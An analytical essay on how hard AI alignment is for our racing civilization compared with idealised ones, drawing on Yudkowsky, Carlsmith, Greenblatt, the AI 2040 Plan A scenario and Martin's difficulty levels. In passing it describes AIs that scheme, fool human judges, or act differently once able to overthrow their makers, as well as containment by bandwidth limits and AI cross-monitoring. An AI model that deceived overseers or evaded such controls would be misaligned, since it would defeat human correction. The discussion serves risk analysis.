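# Measuring the Difficulty of AI Alignment Against an Ideal Civilization and Against the Actual One

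## The claim that alignment is hard for us but manageable for a better civilization

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue aims its makers can safely live with, even when the system is more capable than they are. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. In one of the main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the system's answers, and training strengthens the tendencies that earned good ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they often could not do with a superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible (it is not possible in noughts and crosses, for example).

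A common view is that a careful, coordinated civilization that could take its time would manage to align AI, but that the actual one, with companies and governments racing one another, may well fail, and that the failure could be fatal. People who agree on little else hold versions of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists, writes in an essay on the institute's site that he thinks nothing about alignment is impossible in principle, and that ordinary human science could do it given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Anthropic states in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably approach advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

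Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and unusually plain version of this claim in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area. He counted about 300 alignment researchers against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and about seven people on the OpenAI team working on aligning superhuman systems. He thought most of the alignment research being done was beside the point. But he called alignment "a solvable problem, if we get our act together", and put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction within twenty years at about 5 percent. He compared his optimism to that of someone in February 2020 who thought a covid vaccine could be ready in six months if the government launched something like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for vaccines. He thought alignment research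 in 2023 was more like a few small grants to random laboratories.

His case for "solvable" is weaker than his case for "nobody is trying". He argued that the lack of progress so far is close to zero evidence that the problem is intractable, because the effort people had put into it would not have sufficed to build GPT-4 either. That seems right, but so little effort also provides little evidence that the problem is solvable. His other support is the vaccine analogy and his judgement that alignment had become a machine-learning problem, open to experiment on real models. The analogy is too favourable, because by 2020 people had been making vaccines for two centuries, while nobody had ever aligned anything smarter than its makers.

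A year later, after working on alignment at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner still called the problem "solvable", but he now thought that getting our act together beforehand would not be enough. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he warned that once AI systems automate AI research, going from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman systems might take less than a year, and that getting through that year would demand "extreme competence".

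### Four blanks

The forum post *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* criticizes researchers' tendency to assert solvability in one confident sentence, backed at most by a loose analogy. The claim that "alignment is hard" has the same defect. To judge whether it is true, we have to specify the problem, the actor, the time and resources available, and what counts as success.

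Aschenbrenner's 2023 post specifies all four, though not in one place. The problem is AI whose output people can no longer reliably check. The actor is a set of billion-dollar projects, none of which existed when he wrote, staffed by the best machine-learning researchers. He wants a plan that could work in under five years. Success means that the AI reliably does what its human operator tells it to do, even if that is maximizing paperclips. His claim that the problem is "solvable" might not hold if any of these changed.

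The alignment problem has easier and harder versions, depending on how capable the AI is. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said early in 2026, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Carlsmith takes on a harder version, in which the goal is to align the weakest AI that would count as superintelligent. He sets aside the problem of aligning the strongest AI that anyone could ever build, because he thinks people would do better to tackle it with the weaker AI's help.

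The difficulty of alignment is relative to a reference actor, which might be one company, the whole research field, or a hypothetical civilization like the better worlds that Yudkowsky imagines. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* treats the technical problem and the civilization's competence as separate "profiles", but in practice people find it awkward to grade difficulty without mentioning the actor. *Difficulty of AI alignment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, tries to set out the grades. It suggests that some problems are easy for anyone who foresees them, but that projects without foresight will run into them because a fix for their early forms may fail later. Other problems can be solved with extra effort, but projects that make the effort fall behind careless rivals. For example, making an operating system more secure adds rather more than 5 percent to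 development time and requires programmers who will tolerate many small inconveniences. If such problems together demand a lot of extra effort, the leading projects must coordinate or they will compete by cutting back on safety. These grades seem to describe the work itself, but they depend on the foresight, patience and ability to coordinate of the people doing it.

Yudkowsky puts the most weight on time and resources. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they face a time limit, because weaker and weaker actors become able to build the dangerous system as hardware and algorithms improve. They also face what he calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that nobody could undo a failure.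 He thinks either constraint would be a terrible challenge even without the other.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, denies that developers get only one try. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that they can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He and Yudkowsky disagree largely about how many attempts people get. The evidence so far favours Garriga-Alonso on existing models, but it can't settle the question for the models Yudkowsky has in mind, because nobody has run them.

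Resources are also in dispute. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike expects AI systems to multiply what alignment researchers can do by taking over the engineering, even if the systems' taste in research stays poor. Aschenbrenner hoped for millions of automated researchers, but worried about whether anyone could trust their reports about alignment before confirming that they were aligned. If that worry is sound, the extra labour will be less useful the harder alignment is.

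Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, are among the most direct statements of the claim that alignment is hard for us but manageable for a better civilization. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes the same technical problem under falling levels of political will and lead time, the time people can spend on safety before someone builds the dangerous system. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years of lead time, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75 percent. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and because will and lead time fall together from plan to plan, they don't show which matters more.

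### Two standards of success

The last blank, what the developer has to achieve, gets the least attention, but changing it can reverse the answer even when the other three stay fixed. Suppose one company is about to build a minimal superintelligence, with a two-year lead over its rivals and no outside help. The answer still depends on what the company has to achieve.

Yudkowsky deliberately sets a low standard for solving alignment: "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept an AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could do a particular kind of job, described below. He does not require proofs or a machine that shares human values exactly.

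Carlsmith's standard has two conditions. The first, Safety, is avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs acting against the intentions of their makers and users become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. The second, Benefits, is access to the main good things a superintelligence could do. This condition is met even if people could use the AI to cure cancer and choose not to. To count as having solved the problem rather than avoided it, a company must also have built superintelligent agents and be able to use their main abilities safely.

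As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the same company makes a hundred such attempts. In 40 of them nobody survives. In 30, some people live on in a world that rogue AIs run. In 10, the company keeps control but dares to use its AI only for mathematics, inside a locked-down facility. In the remaining 20, it can safely use the AI for almost anything. Judged by survivors alone, 60 attempts succeed, which is surely the "significant chance" Yudkowsky wants. By Carlsmith's standard, 70 are failures, 20 are solutions, and the other 10 are cases of "handling" the problem. Changing the standard is enough to turn alignment from more likely than not into a long shot, even though the company, the machine and the two years stay the same.

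The choice of standard matters more in practice if outcomes between safety and the death of everyone are likely. Yudkowsky thinks they are very unlikely. In his view, almost all of the difficulty lies in getting the risk of everyone dying below certainty, and whoever manages that could probably get it under 5 percent with only slightly more effort. If he is right, the choice of standard hardly matters. Carlsmith leaves room for messier outcomes, in which many AIs go rogue separately and go on fighting and trading among themselves and with people. The more weight someone gives to such outcomes, the more they need to specify which standard they mean.

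Carlsmith's standard is less strict in one respect, though. Yudkowsky requires an AI to do something "pivotal", big enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AI afterwards. His stock example, which he calls a mild overestimate of what is needed and does not recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. Carlsmith deliberately leaves this requirement out. Suppose the company succeeds completely, but a year later a careless rival loses control of its own system and everyone dies. Yudkowsky would count this as a failure because no one survived, but in Carlsmith's sense the company solved alignment, and he openly accepts that consequence.

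*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* raises a more basic doubt about whether alignment is the kind of problem that has a solution. Alignment may be like geopolitical stability, which people have to maintain and renegotiate for as long as they want it, and which nobody expects a single paper to solve. This objection is strong against anyone who promises permanent safety, but weaker against Carlsmith, whose definition of "solving" alignment doesn't require permanence. He treats it as a milestone, after which people would at least have capable help with whatever comes next.

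### Three uses of the claim

People also use the claim for different purposes. Some use it to make predictions. MIRI's *The Problem* holds that human extinction is the default outcome if governments do not step in to halt AI development. This is a forecast about actual companies and governments, and its accuracy does not depend on any comparison with a better civilization.

A good part of the difficulty of alignment seems to depend on facts that already hold, whether or not anyone knows them. Arbital lists basic propositions in computer science that would make alignment difficult if they are true. Yudkowsky calls it "a fact about the territory, not the map" that human raters make systematic errors, which an AI trained on their ratings would learn. Forecasters often give a probability that alignment is hard, which partly expresses their uncertainty about such facts and can change while the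 facts stay the same. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent after finding current models more aligned than he had anticipated. His lower estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. A forecaster who makes no assumption about future progress also has to predict many decisions that nobody has made yet.

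Others use the claim to explain what would cause a failure. The AI researcher Stuart Russell believes that safe, aligned AI is possible but that nobody will get it without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt says the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), reports that models are becoming more aligned as they grow more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes. The worst news on his list, quoted in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, is that society "is not ready for AI".

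This kind of explanation can be right even if the forecast of disaster is wrong. Aschenbrenner blamed a lack of organised effort and still thought disaster unlikely. The forecast could also be right and the explanation wrong, since everyone might die of a problem that no human civilization would have solved in time. Yudkowsky comes closer to this view than people tend to remember. He describes worlds that start earlier and assign half their string theorists to alignment, and says that many of those worlds "will die anyway".

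The last use of the claim is to argue for delay. *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* argues that technical alignment work will probably not succeed in the time available, so nobody should base their plans on it, even if some people should keep trying. *How hard a problem is alignment?* treats difficulty and timing separately. It first places alignment on a scale, devised by the AI researcher Chris Olah, that measures difficulty against feats such as the steam engine. It then addresses whether the work will be finished in time ("Very likely not").

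The claim alone doesn't imply that AI development should be delayed. Aschenbrenner started from "solvable, if we get our act together" and concluded that governments and companies should quickly spend far more on research. Whether a delay would help depends on whether people can get one and what they do with the extra years. Someone who puts the risk at only 5 percent can reasonably want a delay if its downsides are small enough. Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, warns that an agreement among the big developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in computer hardware and software also stopped worldwide.

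## The reference actors people have used

A civilization could be better placed than ours to align AI if it had a century for the work, could survive its own mistakes, knew things that nobody here will discover for decades, had more able researchers, or could make everyone else stop. People who say that a better civilization would manage alignment often grant it several of these advantages at once, which makes it hard to tell which one they think would be enough.

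### Textbooks, retries and deadlines

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* appeared in 2022, and MIRI hosts a version that he last revised in May 2025. It contains three imaginary actors, each with a different advantage over us.

The actor with the textbook from a hundred years ahead is otherwise just us, with the same researchers, companies and governments. Yudkowsky thinks it would need about six months to align a superintelligence. He illustrates what the textbook might contain with an example from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a simple function. In the field's first decades, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends a correction backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies the correction by the slope of its function. After ten layers of sigmoids, less than a millionth of the correction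 may be left (ignoring the network's weights, which also scale it). The later replacement, ReLU, is f(x) = max(x, 0), which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is exactly 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the correction. ReLU is far simpler than the sigmoid, but the field took decades to find, test and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects that the first attempt to align a superintelligence will rely on the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

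The textbook supplies confidence as well as ideas. Alignment researchers already have many proposals, and some may be right, but nobody can say which would work in a superintelligence. The textbook's owner knows that everything in it works. The owner also needs only six months. Yudkowsky supposes that five other actors will become able to destroy the world about two years after the leader can, so the owner could succeed without asking any rivals to wait and without any change in our politics.

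Another of his actors has no textbook but has a hundred years and unlimited retries. Each time an AI destroys everything, the researchers go back four years and try again, and after a century they know which ideas work. Suppose, to invent a number, that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and nobody learns from the failures. A century has room for 25 four-year attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72 percent. Real researchers would learn from their failures and have a better chance.

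Yudkowsky treats the time limit and the single try as separate constraints, which gives four cases:

| | One critical try | Unlimited safe retries |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The actual situation, which he thinks we are not on course to survive | A grave threat to humanity by historical standards |
| No pressing time limit | Also a grave threat by historical standards | Ordinary science would probably solve alignment in about a century |

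Yudkowsky gives no odds for the two mixed cases, though most real proposals try to move the world into one of them. A treaty that slows AI development relaxes the time limit. Testing weaker systems gives developers something like retries, but he says that only retries on the full-powered system would count. He grants that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expects some problems to appear first in AIs that are already dangerous. For instance, an AI might behave differently once it can actually overthrow its makers, and no safe test can give it that option. If he is wrong about this, careful testing would give an actor most of the benefit of retries without the time machine.

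His remaining actor is the set of wiser worlds that start early and move half their string theorists to alignment. The people in charge there look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to critics. When someone warns of a danger to the whole planet, others respond with a plan or with a reason why it won't happen. These worlds still get only one try, and many of them die. This is an odd ideal, since people usually invoke a wiser civilization on the assumption that it would survive.

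### What an adequate project would need

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, described a better actor on a much smaller scale: a single AI project that a researcher who cared about the common good could join. He wrote the document in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what such a project would look like, and he thought at the time that none existed. He grades six qualities as token, improving or adequate, and some of them as excellent. The distance between token and adequate is large:

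| Quality | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AI | The whole board understands the danger, and would let the technical leaders stand ready to erase the disks if it ever tried to release the AI |
| Closure (keeping research secret) | Staff can leave a discovery unpublished at moderate personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and only people who need a piece of information have it |
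| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | A major government couldn't quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | The leaders don't openly look forward to being dictators | The leaders have an explicit long-term commitment to human values, and put avoiding harm to humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants | The technical lead can originate deep new safety measures and has effectively unlimited influence |
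| Resources | The project is credible enough to attract donors and researchers | The project has a two-year lead over everyone else |

The levels of secrecy and security come from Yudkowsky's forecast that the project would have to spend at least a year with an AI that it could not yet align well enough to use, but that anyone could make lethal by removing the safeguards. He expected that everyone would die if the code leaked during that year. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, because someone could use them to build an unalignable AI with perhaps a tenth of the labour. An adequate project is one that could get through that year. Garriga-Alonso expects progress to be gradual, with no project ever holding such an AI alone. If that is right, there is much less reason for so much secrecy.

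The project can also stop its rivals, but only once its own AI works. It aims for the least capable AI that could carry out a pivotal task.

Yudkowsky thought most projects would fail for lack of alignment mindset. He argued that there are no instructions for acquiring it, and that people with ordinary caution can't reliably recognize someone with more. In 2017 he thought a project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, though he held out some hope for Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. That may have been an honest assessment, but it makes this part of the benchmark nearly useless to anyone else, because an outsider could hardly grade a project without asking one of the three.

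Even a project that met most of these conditions could easily fail. Yudkowsky guessed that if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, managed secrecy, security, the right mindset and trustworthy command, it "might be possible to save the Earth", by which he meant that the odds would begin to rise from near zero.

Yudkowsky added a grade called "unrealistic" for resources only. It describes a single global project that has orders of magnitude more computing power and research labour than anyone else and doesn't answer to Trump, Putin or the United Nations Security Council. Something prevents rival projects from starting. The project can always choose an AI that people can understand over a more capable one, and it can spend ten or more extra years getting alignment right. Yudkowsky wrote that our "distant, surviving cousins" are doing it this way, in branches of history that split from ours centuries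 ago. He advised against trying to create such a project here because he thought the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor.

### Dath ilan

Yudkowsky's most detailed picture of such a civilization is dath ilan, a fictional world in which he would be the average person. He has written hundreds of pages of stories about it, and *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects the passages about AI.

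A few generations before the stories take place, the head of the Keepers, the people whose job is to think about dangerous ideas, told the world's legislators that the universe was more dangerous than they had hoped. She asked for controls, slowdowns and halts on several major technologies, and for far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of all the smart people in the world would pretend to burn out or retire, then work on a secret project. In principle, she could have explained why to the 324 Representatives, but doing so then would have added to the risk.

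Ordinary people in dath ilan never hear that AI might be dangerous. Their schools teach some of the ideas they would need if they did hear it, such as the principle that an intelligent system can have almost any goal. Computer chips have stopped improving, apparently because the people in charge wanted them to.

In one story, prediction markets give a 97 percent chance that people in cryonic storage will eventually be revived. Yudkowsky has confirmed that he takes this to mean dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 percent of cases. The story doesn't imply this on its own, since a civilization might learn to revive people without building an aligned AI. The figure is also evidence only of what the story's author believes.

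Dath ilan presumably has plenty of time and a single critical try, which puts it in roughly the same position as the wiser worlds of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky expects a lot of those worlds to die, but expects dath ilan to survive 97 times in 100. Time and the number of tries therefore determine much less than his two-by-two scheme might suggest, and a lot depends on who is doing the work. The wiser worlds recruit half of the newcomers to one small branch of physics, whereas dath ilan puts a fifth of its best minds to work for generations while computing doesn't advance. Its people are also cleverer than ours, and they largely do what the Keepers want, even without knowing the reason (one character points out that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilization this way). Because dath ilan has all these advantages together, we can't tell from the 97 percent how much any one of them helps.

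### The deal in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has a much more modest ideal. It describes in detail a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They call their proposal Plan A because they recommend it, and they don't claim to be predicting it.

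The actor in the Plan A scenario is only partly ideal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country behaves as it naturally would and tries to thwart America when doing so benefits it. China agrees to the deal because it has similar fears, is losing the race, and would gain from an enforced tie.

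The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design the chips and a few factories make them, all in the two countries or in places under their influence. The governments then track down existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the rest can be traced through sales records. The authors estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent. All the chips they find go to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring technology is not ready, but Alexander thinks it could be within a year or two. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions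 of dollars.

Companies must publish how they train their models, though what customers do with the models stays private. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. This is meant to stop the countries from resuming the race with far more computing power than they had when they left it.

From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on how capable new AI systems may be. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them for alignment research. At first nobody assumes these systems are aligned, so they run in data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that smuggling out a copy would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do. Researchers use whatever good work they can get from these systems to build more trustworthy successors, then hand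 most of the research over to vast numbers of those successors. They hope to eventually build a new kind of AI that people can prove is aligned. Around 2040, governments are confident enough to give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

Alexander says the precautions for expert-level systems would not contain a true superintelligence. Plan A's actor therefore gets many tries at aligning AIs it can contain, but in Yudkowsky's view it would still face a first critical try afterwards.

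The extra decade matters mainly because aligned AIs would do the research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that ten years of work by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but a billion aligned AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years. A billion such AIs would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one year, while the roughly 300 alignment researchers Aschenbrenner counted in 2023 would do 3,000 in a decade. The comparison is crude, because some research has to happen in sequence and the AIs' work is worthless if they are faking it. But the size of the gap shows how much this actor relies on having already solved an easier version of the problem.

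The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, as long as the deal survives. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to lapse. In somewhat more than a decade, a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Better chips and algorithms will eventually put dangerous AI within reach of a university laboratory. Some people in the online discussion with the AI Futures Project prefer a much longer halt. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a race after a failed deal would be more dangerous than if there had never been a deal.

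The description of this actor is also incomplete. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's computers are doing, but gives them no procedures for making decisions. Someone has to decide when to raise the ceiling and when the evidence of safety is good enough, and a benchmark that omits how those decisions are made is hard to compare with real governments.

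Even with all these advantages, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for his own Plan A, which is quite similar. Part of the difference may be that they are estimating different outcomes, since a catastrophe need not be a takeover.

Yudkowsky's ideal actors and Plan A's also handle research differently. The adequate project and dath ilan keep it secret, while Plan A requires companies to publish it. Secrecy makes sense for the adequate project because it can't check on its rivals, so any leak may help them build something lethal. Plan A's governments can check on theirs, and publication helps them do so and lets outsiders look for dangerous practices. Describing an actor as "more cautious than us" is therefore too vague unless we also specify what it can see and whom it can stop.

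### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah's scale compares alignment to things people have built or tried to prove, without using imaginary civilizations. It runs from the steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the scale in November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks alignment is about as hard as the steam engine if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He doesn't expect them to fail in that case, though he thinks failure is possible and would be especially embarrassing. But in his view alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, and we have not seen much evidence against this. He is somewhat sceptical that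 it is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could be close.

Comparing alignment to real feats is attractive because we know roughly what it took to build a steam engine, while nobody can check how dath ilan would do. *How hard a problem is alignment?* points out that anyone using the scale first has to work out how hard each of its labels is. This is difficult because people worked on these problems under such different conditions. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. The inventors of that period had no common deadline, and a burst boiler killed at most the people standing near it. Apollo had government money and a deadline at the end of the 1960s, and it recovered from a 1967 fire that killed three astronauts. Mathematicians have worked on P versus NP for more than fifty years, and a wrong proof does little more than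 embarrass its author. So P versus NP, the hardest label on the scale, has the most forgiving conditions, and none of these efforts had to succeed on the first try.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* rejects Hubinger's confidence about even the easy case, unless governments and developers start taking the risk of extinction more seriously. One reader replied that the steam-engine case may already assume there is no first critical try. In that case, making a superintelligence accept correction might be fairly easy, and it might arrive slowly enough for methods that work on weaker models to carry over. On this reading, someone who disagrees is saying that alignment is harder than building a steam engine.

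That is probably what Hubinger meant. But then "steam engine" describes the conditions as well as the task, and two people who agree about every technical detail could still put alignment at different points on the scale because one expects more chances to fail.

### Ten levels and no actor

Sammy Martin wanted something more precise. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) starts from Olah's idea but ranks difficulty by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's situation:

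1. None: AI is safe by default, unless someone trains it towards bad goals.
2. Reinforcement learning from human feedback.
3. Constitutional AI, in which feedback from an AI covers cases that human feedback misses.
4. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise work that they couldn't check unaided.
5. Scalable oversight with methods that AI research assistants have improved.
6. Oversight with advanced interpretability tools, which look inside a model for signs of deception.
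7. Experiments on AIs that could cause a catastrophe but that people can still contain.
8. Theory that explains how misalignment arises before anyone builds the dangerous system.
9. A fundamentally new kind of AI, to replace deep learning.
10. Nothing at all, because alignment is impossible.

From level 4 onwards, an AI that behaves perfectly in front of human judges may have learned to fool them. From level 8 onwards, AIs gain capabilities so suddenly that nobody can contain them or experiment on them safely. Martin thinks difficulty jumps especially sharply between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. In 2023 he thought it plausible that GPT-4 needed techniques between levels 2 and 3, which was about what developers were using, and he suggested that its successor might need level 5. He saw the aim as keeping the techniques in use ahead of what the newest models required.

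In his list, Martin doesn't specify who applies the technique. He defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to align an AI's behaviour with human values well enough to mitigate the risks. The effort needed depends on the actor, and several details suggest that he had a fairly competent one in mind. He says human feedback is enough at level 2 "when done diligently". At the easy levels, he lists reckless actors and institutional mistakes among the main remaining dangers, so an AI could still go wrong in a level 2 world if the developer was careless. At level 5, someone has to wait for the AI assistants' research and then act on it.

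Martin could reply that this is harmless. An engineer who says that a beam will hold a roof assumes that the builders will install it properly, but the strength of the steel doesn't depend on the builders. That seems right for most of the levels, and level 10 needs no actor at all. Level 7 is harder to defend this way because it applies only while people can still contain the AI, which depends partly on their security and discipline. A careful laboratory might be able to run the experiments on an AI that would escape from a careless one. The careless laboratory would then need a theory worked out in advance, as at level 8, for the same AI.

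### The actors side by side

The table lists what each actor has. It includes the people behind Olah's feats and the unnamed actor in Martin's levels, although neither scale was meant to describe an actor.

| Actor | Time | Retries | Knowledge | Talent | Caution | Coordination | Power to stop others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the textbook | Needs about six months | One critical try | All the simple ideas that work | Same as ours | Same as ours | Same as ours | Hardly needed in six months |
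| Science with a century | 100 years | Unlimited | Same as ours at the start | Ordinary human scientists | Not stated | Not stated | Not needed, as there is no deadline |
| Wiser worlds | An earlier start | One critical try | Real progress on alignment | Half of string theory's recruits | Leaders look for flaws in their own plans | People answer warnings with plans | Not stated |
| Adequate project | A two-year lead | One critical try | Deep understanding of how AI thinks | A technical lead who can originate new safety measures | Everyone expects alignment to be very hard | Within the project | Only once its own AI works |
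| "Unrealistic" global project | Ten or more extra years | One critical try | At least as good as the adequate project's | Far more researchers than anyone else | Prefers AI that people can understand | One project for the world | Something keeps rivals from starting |
| Dath ilan | Generations | Presumably one critical try | Generations of secret research | A fifth of the smart people, in a cleverer population | Very high | Worldwide | Halts on several technologies |
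| Plan A | Until about 2040, or longer if the deal lasts | Many on AIs that people can contain | Published research from every leading company | Vast numbers of expert-level AIs | High in America, ordinary elsewhere | A deal that both sides can verify | Joint control of chips, and the means to destroy new data centres |
| People behind Olah's feats | No common deadline, except for Apollo | Several | What people knew at the time | Inventors, engineers and mathematicians | Varied | National for Apollo, loose for the others | Not needed |
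| Actor in Martin's levels | Not stated | Experiments are possible up to level 7 | Whatever the sufficient technique requires | Not stated, with AI assistants from level 5 | Diligent | Not stated | Not stated |

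## Separating a problem's difficulty from the solver's ability

Martin tried to rank versions of the alignment problem without mentioning who would solve them. This stops working at level 7, because whether people can contain an AI depends partly on their ability. Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* separates the problem from the solver more deliberately, dividing the challenge into a problem profile and a competence profile.

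The problem profile consists of the technical facts that matter for alignment and that people can't change. One example is which training methods make an AI scheme, or pretend to share its makers' aims while working against them. Another is which errors in the training signal lead to which kinds of misalignment. A third is how much less competitive developers become if they insist that AI agents reason in a form people can read. We are uncertain about these facts, but in Carlsmith's picture they are already fixed.

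A civilization's competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid failure. Avoiding failure is a lower standard than solving alignment, because it includes "costly non-failure", in which people keep control but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

Carlsmith traces competence mainly to three "security factors". Each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built so far) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build safely), and the aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell where the range ends and where the next system will fall. Capability restraint is the ability to stop in time. He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely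 (safety progress), a weak torch (risk evaluation), and the option of standing still until the lamp has melted the slime (capability restraint).

He adds a catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", for how well a civilization functions in general. It includes wealth, education, the quality of public debate and whether institutions can be trusted. The imaginary actors differ a lot across the factors. The owner of Yudkowsky's textbook has an enormous amount of safety progress but is otherwise like us. Dath ilan has exceptional restraint and backdrop capacity. Plan A's chip inspections mostly improve risk evaluation and restraint.

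### Three problems and two civilizations

The chance of failure depends on both profiles. Carlsmith describes the calculation in words, and for failure it comes to this:

P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure | profile)

The sum runs over every problem profile we might face. For each one, we multiply the chance that it is the real one by the chance of failing if it is. Suppose there are only three profiles and two civilizations, with invented numbers throughout:

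| Problem profile | Chance that it is the real one | Chance that a racing civilization fails | Chance that a careful civilization fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Hard | 20% | 95% | 70% |

The racing civilization's total risk is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 45.5 percent. The careful civilization's is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 19.3 percent.

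The medium profile accounts for 20 points of the 26-point gap between the two civilizations. On the easy profile even the racing civilization nearly always succeeds, and on the hard one the careful civilization usually fails too. So the claim that alignment is hard for us but manageable for a better civilization really holds only on the medium profile, and someone who makes it is partly guessing which profile we face.

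Suppose a more pessimistic forecaster gives the three profiles chances of 10, 20 and 70 percent. The racing civilization's risk rises to 77 percent and the careful one's to 51 percent, although neither has become less competent.

The formula also helps explain why people change their estimates. When Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk after finding current models more aligned than he had expected, he was mostly changing the first column, because he had learned something about which problem we face. Greenblatt's risk is lower under Plan A than under Plan E because people try harder and have more time, which changes the chance of failing on a given profile. Someone who gives only a total risk doesn't make clear which column they are worried about.

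Carlsmith uses the formula to argue that people should improve competence wherever it does the most expected good, which is different from trying to be safe however hard the problem turns out to be. In the table, cutting the racing civilization's failure rate by 10 points on the medium profile lowers its total risk by 5 points, while the same cut on the hard profile lowers it by only 2. He warns that people who insist on provably safe AI may neglect less elegant methods that would help. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die."

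### Which facts belong to nature

The calculation assumes that both civilizations have the same chance of facing each problem profile. That assumption may not hold if a civilization's own choices affect which profile it faces.

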